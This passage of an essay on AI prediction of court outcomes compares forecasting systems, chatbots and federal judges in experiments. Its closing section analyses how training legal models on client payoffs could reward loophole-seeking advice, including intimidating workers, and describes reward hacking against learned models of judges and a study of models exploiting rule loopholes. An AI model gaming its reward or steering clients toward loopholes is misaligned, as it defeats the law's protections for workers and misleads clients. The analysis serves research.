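Stiglitz built a system that comes close to meeting that standard. He took Llama 3.1, an open model that Meta released in July 2024, and trained it further on Supreme Court cases from the 2010 to 2023 terms. The inputs were the lower court's decision, the briefs and the transcript of oral argument, which other language models had condensed into structured notes. The system gives a probability that each justice will vote to reverse, and a simulation turns these into a probability for the case. The test was the 2024 term, whose rulings all came after Llama's release. (If any of the models that wrote the notes were newer than the rulings, some knowledge of the results could have slipped in that way.)

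| Forecaster, 2024 term | Votes right | Cases right |
|---|---|---|
| Always "reverse" | 65% | 73% |
| Method of Ruger and colleagues, retrained | 68% | 72% |
| Method of Katz, Bommarito and Blackman, retrained | 68% | 73% to 75% |
| Players of the forecasting game FantasySCOTUS | 81% | 76% |
| Stiglitz's system | 74% | 82% |

The 82% is the best result in the table for cases, but it comes from only 56 cases. The system predicted 46 correctly, while predicting "reverse" every time would have got 41 right. With so few cases, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so the system's lead over the human players could be luck. It correctly predicted 39 of the 41 reversals but only 7 of the 15 affirmances, so it would have been less useful than the 82% suggests to a client who had won in the court below and wanted to know whether the win would last.

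The system's probabilities were fairly reliable, differing from the actual frequencies by about six percentage points on average. Its Brier score for votes was 0.17. Stiglitz compares this with 0.35 for a forecaster who is certain of reversal every time. A more demanding comparison is a forecaster who gives every vote a 65% chance of reversal, which would score about 0.23.

Some of the system's errors came from relying on ideology where the law decided the matter. In *Thompson v. United States*, the Court held that a statute punishing false statements does not cover statements that are misleading but not false. The system expected Justices Alito and Thomas to uphold the defendant's conviction, probably because they are usually unsympathetic to criminal defendants, but both voted to reverse. It also missed five of the six cases in which the Court unanimously affirmed.

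*Predicting the Court* (Stillwell and Harrington, 2026) found the same tendency in general-purpose models. The study asked GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 to forecast every argued case of the 2025 term, which began after all four models were released. The models did surprisingly well on some aspects, but much of their success with individual justices came from the Court's usual ideological line-up. They forecast too many ideological splits, especially in politically charged cases that the Court decided on narrow, technical grounds. Because a technical point often decided the case, crude realism makes for worse forecasts as well as worse law.

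People can still rival prediction systems. Josh Blackman, who founded FantasySCOTUS and worked on the 2017 study, writes on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) that the best players got up to 85% of cases right. He thinks the Court has since become more predictable. Justice Sotomayor, whose votes Stiglitz's system forecast correctly 86% of the time, said such tools show "we're way too predictable", according to the Washington Examiner's *Sonia Sotomayor says AI foreseeing Supreme Court rulings*.

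There is less evidence about the commercial products that lawyers buy. In June 2026 the National Law Review published a trial of CoCounsel, Harvey and LexisNexis's Protégé on *Chatrie*, a pending Supreme Court case about searches. All three forecast reversal. The organisers stress that the trial used one case, one prompt and one run per product. Petitioners, who ask for reversal, win at least 66% of the time according to the legal analyst Adam Feldman, so these forecasts would be weak evidence of skill even if they were right.

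### Ordinary lawsuits

The Supreme Court hears some sixty cases a year and chooses them partly for their difficulty. A firm that misclassifies its workers will face a trial court, where most claims are more routine. Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on trial courts in *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*. They collected 102,721 civil cases from state and federal courts in 12 US states. Each time someone filed a document, they forecast whether the plaintiff would win, lose or settle, using only what was on the record by then. They trained on the earliest 80% of cases and tested on the rest.

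The system's forecasts were right 61% of the time, compared with 45% for always guessing "settlement". When it gave a win or a loss a probability above 90%, it was right 95% to 97% of the time, but it made forecasts that confident for only about one document in twenty. When the probability was in the middle of the range, it was right about half the time.

More information improved the forecasts only slightly. A version given only basic features, such as the type of claim and of party, scored 58%. Adding the full text, similar past cases and the records of the judge and the law firms raised the score to 61%, and almost all of the gain was in cases that were fairly clear to begin with. Forecasts also didn't become more certain as a lawsuit went on and more was filed. Lera and colleagues can't tell whether the hard cases are hard because the law is indeterminate or because the parties know things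 that the record doesn't contain. The data therefore can't show whether disputed cases have right answers, as Dworkin believed they do.

Language models have also done poorly on hard cases. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5, all now well out of date, which side should win in disputes that had split the judges who heard them. The models' answers matched the court's decisions between 46% and 54% of the time, and matched one another more often than that.

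### What the labels leave out

*The Ethics of Automating Legal Actors* (2023) notes that parties to a legal dispute usually settle before trial. A classifier trained on judgments therefore has no data on those disputes, which differ from the ones that are litigated. In a well-known economic model by George Priest and Benjamin Klein, people litigate when they disagree about who would win, which happens mostly when the case is close. Stiglitz's forecasts largely fit this model. The predicted probabilities of reversal clustered a little above 50%, with few certain losers, though the Supreme Court's choice of which cases to hear also affects that pattern.

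Suppose workers sue 100 firms for misclassification. Eighty of the firms have hopeless cases and settle. The other twenty have arguable cases, go to judgment and win half of them. A classifier trained on the judgments would predict a 50% win rate for such firms. If all 100 had gone to judgment, about 10% would have won. A firm with a hopeless case that relied on the 50% figure would greatly overestimate its chances.

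Disputes can also drop out before a court rules on the merits. In 2015 the European Court gave 891 judgments on the merits and rejected or struck out about 83,700 applications, which it doesn't report. The 79% accuracy that Aletras and colleagues achieved therefore applies only to cases that reach a judgment on the merits. Court records also leave out workers who never complain and employers who followed the law and gave nobody a reason to sue.

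Even in decided cases, an outcome label may not show how the court applied the law. Lera and colleagues include settlement as an outcome, which most studies don't, but their "plaintiff loss" label covers dismissals on procedural grounds as well as on the merits. A worker who filed too late gets the same label as a worker who lost because he was a contractor. An employer can't learn from the first result how to classify workers.

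### Claims that fail

Lawyers learn the limits of a rule largely from the claims that courts reject. Valvoda, Cotterell and Teufel (2022) asked in *On the Role of Negative Precedent in Legal Outcome Prediction* whether prediction systems learn those limits. They also used cases from the European Court of Human Rights, where applicants claim that a state has breached particular articles of the human rights convention and judges accept or reject each claim.

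The usual label for an article is 1 if the Court found a breach and 0 if it didn't. The 0 covers both articles the Court considered and found were not breached and articles nobody raised. A system can therefore do well by matching topics. For example, it can link a description of a filthy prison cell to the ban on inhuman treatment without learning what makes a cell breach that ban.

Valvoda and colleagues measured how well systems predict court outcomes using the F1 score, which combines the share of a system's positive answers that are right with the share of true positives it finds, on a scale from 0 to 100. A standard language model of the time scored 75 at finding successful claims. When they trained it to find rejected claims, it scored 10, slightly below the 11 for random guessing.

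They then built a system that follows the steps of a case. One part estimates the chance that a lawyer would raise the article, and another estimates the chance that the claim succeeds if raised. The probability of a rejected claim is

P(rejected) = P(raised) × (1 − P(succeeds if raised))

If a lawyer is 80% likely to raise an article and the claim would then have a 60% chance of success, there is a 48% chance that the court finds a breach, a 32% chance that it rejects the claim, and a 20% chance that nobody raises the article. This system scored 24 on rejected claims, more than double the earlier result but still poor. Rejected claims are hard to find because they are rare among all possible claims. The models were also small by today's standards, and a newer one might do much better. Still, a system could score 75, which had seemed to show a grasp of human rights law, with almost no ability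 to identify the limits of a right.

The contractor firm needs that ability if it wants to change its practices and stay within the law, because it has to know which facts made other workers' claims fail. A system that has learned only what successful claims look like can flag the firm's resemblance to firms that lost in the past, but it can't reliably identify what to change.

### France's ban on profiling judges

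In France, Article 33 of the March 2019 justice reform act forbids anyone to reuse the names of judges and court clerks to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict their professional practices. Offenders face up to five years in prison. Companies may still make other forecasts, such as predicting the result of a dismissal claim from its facts.

France's Constitutional Council upheld the ban that same month. It reasoned that profiles of individual judges could lead to pressure on them and to litigants picking their court strategically. Profiles can also be unfair. A judge assigned many weak appeals will look harsh. French panels also issue a single judgment and keep their votes secret, so a presiding judge may get the blame for a decision he or she opposed.

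Critics of the ban answer that judges exercise public power and the public should be able to check whether they do so evenly. In 2016 the French lawyer Michaël Benesty published figures suggesting that some administrative judges rejected appeals against deportation far more often than others. A person facing deportation has an interest in knowing that. Another argument, like Pepper's about inspection rates, is based on equality. Lawyers who appear in a court every week already know its judges' habits, so the ban mostly affects clients who can't afford those lawyers.

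In the US data, a ban like France's would make forecasts only slightly less accurate. Lera and colleagues found that the records of judges and law firms added little accuracy once a system had the case file and similar past cases, though the similar cases may already reflect what those judges tend to do. The finding is also a reason for caution about products that sell win rates by judge or by firm. Individual tendencies matter much more at the Supreme Court, where the same nine people decide every case. The French ban therefore probably does the most harm to research on whether judges treat like cases alike, and a ban with an exception for such research would have been easier to defend.

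Courts can make their decisions easier or harder to predict without the threat of prison. Stiglitz points out that the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, began announcing earlier which judges would hear a case, which makes forecasting easier. A court that wanted to make forecasting harder could announce the judges later, leave opinions unsigned or stop publishing dissents. Each change would also make it harder for the public to see how judges reason.

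### What a sound forecast can tell a client

Suppose the inspector has come, and the contractor firm is being sued and has a settlement offer. If a system forecasts a 60% chance of losing $400,000, the expected loss is $240,000. An error of six points either way, the average for Stiglitz's system, would put it between $216,000 and $264,000. Leaving legal costs aside, the firm should accept an offer of $150,000 and refuse one of $300,000, so the forecast is precise enough for either decision. The forecast may well be better than the firm's own judgment. Studies that Lera and colleagues cite found that lawyers are often overconfident about their cases, and that parties who turn down a settlement frequently do worse at trial.

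The firm should still ask where the 60% came from. The vendor should provide test results on cases later than those the system trained on, a simple baseline's score on the same cases, and evidence that past forecasts of 60% came true about 60% of the time in this kind of court. It should also specify which outcome the percentage refers to. Winning at judgment, winning or settling, and avoiding a finding that the workers are employees are different outcomes, and a vendor can make its product look better by choosing which one to report.

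Some narrow forecasts come with a reason the client can check. The US Social Security Administration uses a program that checks draft benefits decisions for mistakes, such as failing to address a medical condition that the applicant raised. Such an omission would almost certainly lead an appeal body to send the decision back, so the program is in effect forecasting the result of an appeal. Kapoor and colleagues recommend this kind of use because everything the program needs is in the claim and the draft. The official who gets the warning also learns what the law requires and can correct the draft.

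The 60% figure is much less useful to the manager deciding how to hire next month, because it comes from firms that fought their cases to judgment, and the manager's firm may have a far weaker case than they did.

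## Experiments comparing language models with judges

Most people who want a court forecast don't have a tested prediction system for their kind of case, so they ask a general chatbot what a court would do. The answer may be a forecast, or it may be the model's own reading of the law phrased as a forecast. When judges follow the law, the two would be the same, so nobody can tell which one the model gave. Two experiments with American federal judges help distinguish them, because the judges often departed from what the law seemed to require. Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Shivam Saran have since given the same cases to language models.

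### The war-crimes appeal

In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (2016), Spamann and Klöhn had 31 federal judges decide an appeal against a war-crimes conviction. They adapted the case of a Yugoslav army chief whom an international tribunal had convicted of aiding crimes against Muslim civilians. The legal question was whether giving an army general support is enough to make someone guilty of aiding its crimes, or whether that person must have "specifically directed" the help towards them.

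Each judge received one of four versions of the case. In two, an earlier appeal decision held that specific direction was unnecessary, which supported affirming the conviction. In the other two, a different decision held that it was necessary, which supported reversing. Spamann and Klöhn also replaced the defendant with one of two invented men. One was a Croat who regretted the violence and helped lead a reconciliation commission after the war. The other was a Serb who ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. A strict formalist would follow the precedent whichever man was the defendant, while a realist would expect the man's character to make a difference.

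In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave each version of the case 25 times to GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model when they began. The trial judgment, at about 164,000 words, was too long for the model, so it worked from summaries of the judgment and the precedent. They also compared its decisions with those of 91 law students, whom Spamann and Klöhn (2024) had tested on the same case in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* The table gives the share of each group that affirmed the conviction.

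| Defendant | Precedent supports | Judges | GPT-4o | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic | Affirming | 40% | 100% | 91% |
| Sympathetic | Reversing | 83% | 80% | 60% |
| Unsympathetic | Affirming | 100% | 96% | 92% |
| Unsympathetic | Reversing | 88% | 72% | 61% |

The defendant's character affected the judges' decisions, but the precedent had no detectable effect. The judges affirmed 93% of the time for the unsympathetic defendant and 56% for the sympathetic one. GPT-4o affirmed 98% of the time when the precedent supported affirming and 76% when it supported reversing, and the defendant's character made no significant difference. The students also followed the precedent rather than their sympathies.

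None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. They mostly discussed precedent and the statute, so anyone who read only those reasons would think the judges had decided the case on the law. A language model learns about judges largely from texts like these. Posner and Saran suspect that GPT-4o absorbed the "official story", in which judges apply clear rules and have little discretion. Training it further on judges' opinions might not help, since the opinions leave out the sympathy that seems to have influenced the decisions.

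### Predicting instead of deciding

Posner and Saran then gave GPT-4o the same materials and asked it to forecast how many of 25 judges would affirm the conviction and how many would reverse it. The last column below shows the real judges' decisions converted to the same scale.

| Defendant | Precedent supports | Forecast to affirm | Real judges, out of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic | Affirming | 18 | 10 |
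| Sympathetic | Reversing | 18 | 21 |
| Unsympathetic | Affirming | 18 | 25 |
| Unsympathetic | Reversing | 17 | 22 |

GPT-4o's forecasts hardly changed with the facts. When the defendant was sympathetic and precedent supported conviction, it forecast that 72% of judges would affirm, but only 40% did. On average, its forecasts differed from the judges' actual rate by 23 percentage points, slightly more than the 21-point difference when it decided the cases itself.

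However, the forecast averaged 71%, close to the share of all the judges who affirmed, which was about 74%. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o may have relied on the fact that appeal courts usually affirm. If so, its answer was a base rate, which is useful to an insurer with hundreds of appeals but not to a client with one. A forecaster who gave 74% every time would also have missed by about 21 points.

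This result therefore only partly supports the idea that a model asked for a forecast just restates the formal law. If GPT-4o had done only that, it should have forecast far fewer votes to affirm when the precedent supported reversing. But it did leave out the defendant's character, and its explanations were entirely legal. They described the prosecution's argument as convincing and acknowledged that a minority of judges might reverse because of precedent or a narrower definition of aiding and abetting.

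Posner and Saran describe the task as forecasting how 25 US federal judges would decide, but the prompt they print refers to 25 judges of the tribunal's own appeals court. GPT-4o may therefore have been forecasting the decisions of a different group of judges from the one in the last column.

Human experts did badly at a similar task. Before publishing, Spamann and Klöhn surveyed law professors, who predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant's character. The professors, too, expected judges to follow the law more closely than the judges did.

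### Other prompts and newer models

Posner and Saran tried several other ways to make GPT-4o decide like the judges. In one prompt, they told it that real judges often consider sympathy and that it should do the same. The average gap fell to 18 points, the smallest for any prompt, but only because GPT-4o had stopped responding to the precedent. The defendant's character still had no significant effect. In its opinions, GPT-4o acknowledged his work for reconciliation and then treated it as irrelevant to his guilt.

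Posner and Saran also gave GPT-4o *The Case of the Speluncean Explorers*, a 1949 article by the legal philosopher Lon Fuller in which five fictional judges disagree about trapped cavers who killed and ate a companion. They asked how each of the five would rule on the sympathetic defendant when the precedent supported affirming. GPT-4o predicted that two would affirm, two would reverse and one would not decide. But when they told it to decide the case itself using each judge's philosophy in turn, it affirmed every time. Its "realist" opinion cited the realities of modern warfare as a reason to apply the precedent.

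GPT-4o could therefore describe judges who depart from precedent, even though its own decisions didn't change. A lawyer who wants a forecast from a model like this would probably learn more by asking how particular kinds of judge would rule than by telling it to think like a realist.

The defendant's character affected GPT-4o's answers only when the prompt told it to act as a legal scholar assessing whether the trial court had been right. Posner and Saran report that in this role it agreed more often with the conviction of the sympathetic man, which is the opposite of what the judges did, yet they say the prompt brought it closer to the judges. Unless the paper misreports the direction of the effect, the prompt made character matter without making GPT-4o better at imitating the judges.

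They repeated the original task, in which the model decides the appeal, with newer models and different randomness settings. Twelve of the 14 reruns were closer to the students than to the judges. Gemini 3 Pro, among the most advanced models they tested, differed from the judges by about 60 points on average, nearly three times as much as GPT-4o. Always following the precedent would give a difference of about 58 points, so Gemini 3 Pro probably followed it almost every time.

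GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason step by step before answering, came closest to the judges, with a gap of 7 points. At a slightly lower randomness setting, its gap was 25 points and it tended to decide against the precedent, so the close match was probably luck. Posner and Saran report the forecasting test only for GPT-4o, now an old model, and a newer one might forecast these judges better.

### The car accident and the damages cap

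In the second experiment, reported in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a more ordinary dispute, about a car accident. A passenger had suffered severe injuries while her friend was driving, and a court had valued her pain, scarring and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. Nebraska law would give her the full amount, while Kansas law then capped such damages at $250,000. The judges only had to decide which state's law applied.

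The answer depended on which state the judge was sitting in. Wyoming has a firm rule that the law of the place of the accident applies. South Dakota has a looser standard, which applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann took that to be the state where both people lived at the time of the accident.

The experiment varied the court, the place of the accident and which of the two people was more sympathetic (one might be a paramedic and the other a drug dealer). If the accident was in Kansas, both people lived in Nebraska, and if it was in Nebraska, both lived in Kansas. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) ran GPT-5 on each of the eight conditions 25 times, and it gave the expected legal answer in all 200 runs. The judges gave that answer in 32 of 61 cases, or 52%.

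| Court | Accident in | Expected law | Judges who applied it, driver sympathetic | Judges who applied it, passenger sympathetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | Kansas | Kansas (cap) | 2 of 2 | 1 of 3 |
| Wyoming | Nebraska | Nebraska (no cap) | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| South Dakota | Kansas | Nebraska (no cap) | 9 of 12 | 7 of 13 |
| South Dakota | Nebraska | Kansas (cap) | 4 of 12 | 2 of 11 |

Sympathy had no significant effect on either the judges or GPT-5 this time. The judges seem to have disliked the cap on the passenger's damages. They applied it about as often when the law called for it (9 of 28 judges, or 32%) as when it did not (10 of 33, or 30%).

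Posner and Saran attribute this to a wish to do justice. The judges had just read a gruesome account of the injuries, and a cap can seem unfair to any victim, however unlikeable. Fourteen state supreme courts have struck down caps of this kind. But the numbers are too small to establish this explanation, and other explanations are possible. Klerman and Spamann report, in a summary published by Lutzi (2023) in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, that judges who were supposed to use South Dakota's standard tended to apply the law of the place of the accident instead.

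Of the 26 South Dakota judges who departed from the expected answer, 14 mistakenly wrote that the driver and passenger lived in different states. They counted the driver's move after the accident, which the law disregards. GPT-4o, which gave the expected answer 90% of the time, made the same mistake in 12 of its 21 wrong decisions. It also mentioned the cap in seven of them, but no judge who made the same wrong choice did.

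Among the other models, Gemini 3 Pro matched GPT-5's perfect score, while Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 scored 50%, slightly below the judges. GPT-4.1 applied the law of the shared home state every time, even in Wyoming, where the rule plainly required something else.

### When a forecast only restates the law

If the passenger's lawyer had used GPT-5's decision as a forecast of the court's, it would have matched 52% of the judges. A forecast of "no cap" in every case, with no legal analysis, would have matched 42 of the 61, or 69%. GPT-5 might have done better if asked directly what the judges would do. But a model that works out the legal answer and predicts that the court will reach it will fail wherever judges have a habit that isn't part of the law. On the contractor question, such a model would apply the tests for employment and could miss the reliance on occupation that Alexander and Feizollahi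 found.

Models don't always err in this direction. Stillwell and Harrington found that they forecast too many ideological splits at the Supreme Court. The difference may come from what people write about each court. Journalists and scholars often discuss the justices' politics, but few people write about how a federal trial judge feels about damages caps, so a model asked about a trial judge will probably fall back on the formal law.

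In Five Minute Law's *Can AI Meet the Legal Realist Challenge?*, the Texas trial lawyer Zach Wolfe distinguishes the "paper rule", which courts state in their opinions, from the "real rule", which explains how they decide. He doubted that AI would ever tell a client that a claim is probably barred but that "Judge Smith" hardly ever dismisses cases before trial. Then he asked Google whether a Texas court would find irreparable injury when a former employee breaks a non-compete agreement. In his view the real rule is that the trial judge does what seems fair, and he admitted that the AI's answer was "pretty good". One answer proves little, and Wolfe had already explained the real rule on his blog. A model can report judges' habits if someone has written them down, but lawyers never write down most of what they know about their local judges.

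A user can test whether a forecast only restates the law by asking separately for the best reading of the law and the court forecast, using a set of cases in which judges departed from the expected answer. If the two replies always agree, the forecast adds nothing to the reading.

### Did the judges get the law wrong?

The comparison between models and judges depends on the experimenters' view of the correct legal answer. That view is open to dispute in South Dakota, where the standard requires judges to consider where the injury and the conduct took place as well as where the parties lived. Posner and Saran themselves doubt that this standard permits only one result. One judge chose Kansas law on legal grounds that a court could accept. The judge reasoned that the accident, the car rental and the medical treatment were all in Kansas, and that the shared home in Nebraska was trivial by comparison.

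If every South Dakota decision was permissible, only the 13 Wyoming judges could have been wrong, and 10 of them followed the rule. GPT-5's lead would then shrink from 48 percentage points to 23 and would depend on the three judges who did not follow it.

The expected answer in the war-crimes case is also doubtful. The precedent, which Spamann and Klöhn describe as weak, was persuasive rather than binding, so a judge could decline to follow it without breaking any rule. The defendant's character may also have been relevant, since a judge might treat remorse as evidence of the defendant's intent, although no judge gave that reason.

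The judges also worked in unusual conditions, with less than an hour and no clerks or colleagues to consult. Three of the 31 judges in the war-crimes case voted to reverse after writing reasons that pointed to affirming, and Spamann and Klöhn later corrected those votes. In a real case, the other side's lawyer would have told a judge that the driver's later move didn't count. Court forecasts concern judges who have that help, so the experiments probably exaggerate how far real rulings depart from the law.

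The samples of judges are very small. The war-crimes experiment had about eight judges for each version, while one Wyoming condition had two judges and another had three. The judges affirmed the sympathetic man's conviction twice as often when the precedent supported reversing it. Neither formalism nor realism would predict this result, and it may be due to chance. Running a model 25 times is more like asking one person the same question 25 times than like asking 25 people, so it doesn't solve the problem of small samples.

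Holste and Spamann (2025), in *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making*, argue that only fairly realistic experiments, especially ones with real judges, are plausibly informative about real courts. By that standard, these two experiments are among the better evidence available. But Holste and Spamann warn that when an experiment leaves much of judges' behaviour unexplained, law or something else could account for it. The judges in the car accident case may have been following their own views of the law.

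Posner and Saran argue that GPT-4o is probably a worse judge than the professionals because it decides like a student, and few people would prefer students on the bench. This isn't very convincing, since an experienced judge can be better at the job overall but worse at applying a precedent in an hour. A client seeking legal advice could do well with an adviser who resembles a careful law student if they want the best reading of the law, but that adviser would be poor at predicting what courts will do.

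### Answers that change

GPT-5 gave identical answers across all 25 runs of each car accident condition, but models have been much less consistent on harder questions. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme asked models each of 500 questions from split appeals 20 times, with identical wording and randomness at its lowest setting. Claude 3.5 named different winners in different runs for 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o for 43% and Gemini 1.5 for 50.4%. A legal expert reviewed pairs of conflicting answers and found no unsound analysis. The models had weighed the same arguments differently in different runs.

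The data don't support treating this variation as a forecast, for example by giving a worker a 70% chance of winning because a model named the worker as the winner in 14 runs out of 20. Whether one model's answers to a question varied was only weakly related to whether another's did, with correlations between 0.12 and 0.18. The variation therefore mostly reflects the model and not how close the case is. A Virginia judge lost his job for deciding a custody dispute by tossing a coin. A model's answer can also depend on chance, but a client who asks only once gets a well-argued answer and has no way of knowing that the next run might favour the other side.

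Posner and Saran also found some instability when they repeated their 100 GPT-4o decisions with the same seeds, which are numbers meant to reproduce the same output. Twenty-four decisions changed, although the overall pattern held. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) notes that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's questions require a model to weigh every issue in a case, so their result may not apply to a narrow question about what a word means. The car accident case was also narrow, and GPT-5 still gave the expected answer every time when Posner and Saran told it in the prompt that it was in an experiment.

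Newer models remain sensitive to how well each side argues. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, used 15 appeals from the US, England and Wales, and Ireland on which judges had disagreed. Four models wrote arguments for each side, and 20 models or versions of models acted as judge. Suttle and Lillis assigned the advocates to sides at random, so each would have won about half the time if the quality of argument made no difference. The stronger advocate won between 58% and 71% of the time on average, depending on which model was judging. With GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro as judges, the figure was about 60% to 63%.

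A good judge should respond to good arguments, so some effect is desirable. But it is dangerous in legal advice because a chatbot usually gets only one side's account. A manager who describes the workers as "independent business owners" is effectively arguing the firm's case, with nobody arguing for the workers.

### Objections to models as interpreters

Some judges and scholars want to use models for the narrower task of finding the ordinary meaning of legal words. In 2024 the US appeals judge Kevin Newsom wrote a separate opinion in an insurance case about whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping". He suggested that judges consider asking models such as ChatGPT, because the models learn from everyday language and anyone can use them. Supporters cite tests based on a rule against vehicles in a park, in which models' answers about buses, bicycles and ambulances correlated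 with those of 2,800 people surveyed.

Pruss and Allen (2025), in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, object that consulting language models doesn't remove judges' discretion, since interpreting a text by its ordinary meaning still involves choices about what to ask and which context counts. Newsom answers that models are probably harder to manipulate than dictionaries, at least if judges document their research. Dictionaries do leave room for choice. For example, a Florida judge struck down a mask mandate on public transport after choosing the narrower of two dictionary senses of "sanitation". Documentation would let others criticise such a choice but wouldn't stop a judge from making it.

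Pruss and Allen's more basic objection is that applying a legal word involves a value judgment. Whether the park rule excludes an ambulance depends partly on what harm the rule is meant to prevent, and counting how people use the word "vehicle" can't settle that. They add that popular usage has no democratic authority to decide what a law means, even if a model could report it perfectly. Newsom can reply that he wants models to be only one of several tools, which leaves the decision with the judge.

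The objection about authority, like Postema's criticism of machines that govern, has less force against an adviser, but the objection about values still applies. A model's estimate of how most people would understand "employee" is a forecast about readers, just as the 60% is a forecast about judges. That estimate may be evidence for the best reading, but the contractor firm also needs to know how the statute defines the word and whom it was meant to protect.

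## Whether training on outcomes leads to loophole-seeking advice

A forecast of a court's decision treats the firm's conduct as fixed. If a manager also asks what the firm should change, the system has to compare plans. The most profitable plan may be a loophole, meaning conduct that fits a rule's wording, or avoids its penalty, while defeating its purpose. Whether training on outcomes makes such advice more likely depends on which outcomes the training rewards.

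### Rewards for accuracy and rewards for payoff

Outcome prediction rewards a system for accurate forecasts. Suppose the system reports a chance *q* that the firm will lose, the true chance is *p*, and the measure is the Brier score, where lower is better. The average score is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The forecast affects only the second part, which is zero when *q* equals *p*. If the true chance is 60%, an honest forecast scores 0.24 on average, and a forecast of 30% scores a worse 0.33. Recommending new contracts to the firm would not improve the score, because the facts of the case are already settled.

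The exception is a system that advises firms and is later scored on those same firms' cases. The first part, *p*(1 − *p*), shrinks as the result becomes more certain, so the system would gain by steering firms towards conduct with a predictable result, lawful or not. Training on old judgments avoids this problem, since today's advice can't change them.

Outcome optimisation rewards a system for the client's result. For a plan *x*, the firm's expected gain is

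*V*(*x*) = *S*(*x*) − *e*(*x*) × *p*(*x*) × *F*

where *S* is the saving, *e* the enforcement odds, *p* the chance of losing in court and *F* the penalty. Here the system chooses *x*, so it can raise its reward by finding a plan that lowers *p*. Suppose new paperwork, in which the workers declare that they run their own businesses, cuts the court risk from 60% to 30%. The expected penalty falls from $12,000 to $6,000. Supervisors still set the shifts and the workers still get no overtime pay, so their situation is the same as before, except that they would now find it harder to win a claim.

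The table compares this plan with some others, again using invented figures.

| Plan | Chance of inspection | Chance of losing | Expected penalty | Firm's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the workers as employees | 5% | 0% | $0 | $0 |
| Call them contractors | 5% | 60% | $12,000 | $38,000 |
| Add the paperwork | 5% | 30% | $6,000 | $44,000 |
| Pressure the workers not to complain | 2.5% | 60% | $6,000 | $44,000 |
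| Give the workers real independence | 5% | 10% | $2,000 | $48,000, less the cost of losing control |

Under the formula, better documents and intimidating the workers score the same. Real independence scores higher only if losing control of the work costs the firm less than $4,000. The system's builder could add a term that penalises illegal plans, but the system would then need a best reading of the law to apply that term.

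Even if a model is trained only to predict accurately, its users can still search for loopholes themselves. An adviser could try twenty versions of a contract in a tool like Blue J's and keep the one with the most favourable forecast.

### Searching against a model of judges

Real courts are too slow to grade thousands of plans during training, so a system would have to test its plans on a learned model of judges, which makes mistakes. Suppose an adviser drafts 20 versions of the contract, and all of them leave the firm with a 60% chance of losing. If the forecasts contain independent random errors with a standard deviation of six percentage points, the lowest of the 20 forecasts will be about 49% on average. With 1,000 versions, it will be about 41%. The firm would be choosing that version only because of the model's error, and its chance of losing would still be 60%.

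Some errors will be systematic. For example, the contracts in past cases that let workers send a substitute may have come mostly from firms whose workers really were independent. A classifier trained on those cases would learn to associate the clause with contractor status. If a system then puts the clause in every contract, the clause stops being a sign of independence, but the classifier still predicts a lower chance that a court will find the workers to be employees. This is reward hacking, in which a model scores well on its training measure without doing what its builders intended.

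A search may find paperwork for which the model forecasts a low risk of losing in court. If judges would accept that paperwork, the workers lose their protection. Otherwise, the firm loses its case after relying on bad advice. A second forecasting model trained on different cases might catch some of these mistakes, though the two models could easily share others.

Learned graders of legal quality have similar weaknesses. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) uses mainly Chinese law to test reward models, which grade another model's answers during training. It found that strong general-purpose models were the most reliable graders on legal tasks, ahead of existing models trained specifically for grading.

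### What builders of legal models reward

Training for published legal models mostly rewards correctness. *Unilaw-R1* (2025) uses a second model to check each answer for logical consistency, legal validity and agreement with the expected legal outcome. *LegalΔ* (2025) combines rewards that a program can verify with a bonus for varied lines of reasoning. The graders in *LexReward* don't need a reference answer. In *Closing the Loop*, the checking program can grade each intermediate step, which should make it harder for a model to get a reward by reaching the right result for a bad reason.

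None of these systems is rewarded for saving clients money, so they are poor evidence that legal AI already seeks loopholes. But a company could create such a reward unintentionally by training a general chatbot on its users' approval. If users approve of advice that saves them money, the training will favour that advice.

### Experiments on models that score points under rules

No published study has directly tested whether training a legal AI on its clients' results moves its advice towards loopholes. Researchers could do so by training one copy of a model on forecast accuracy and another on clients' results, then having employment lawyers grade both sets of advice without knowing which model wrote which.

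Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, came closest to testing whether training on outcomes leads to loophole-seeking advice. They built 72 simulated rule systems. Of these, 32 reconstruct real rules as they stood before regulators or courts closed known loopholes, including the US rule on when company insiders may sell shares. Another 20 are invented institutions with planted loopholes, and the last 20 adapt those institutions to fictional worlds, such as a magical academy.

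An open model, Qwen3-30B, read the rules and the scoring scheme and wrote plans for getting a high score. Its instructions did not mention loopholes. A second model predicted each plan's outcome and scored it. Whenever a plan exploited a gap, the simulation added an amendment to close it, and later plans that broke the amendment earned nothing. Liu and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with three methods that did not train the model further, allowing about 60 plans per rule system. The table gives the share of the known loopholes that each method found.

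| Method | Real rules | Invented institutions | Fictional worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, all plans written at once | 54% | 44% | 61% |
| Untrained, shown each new amendment | 43% | 46% | 51% |
| Untrained, best plans combined and varied | 53% | 52% | 59% |
| Reinforcement learning | 61% | 52% | 52% |

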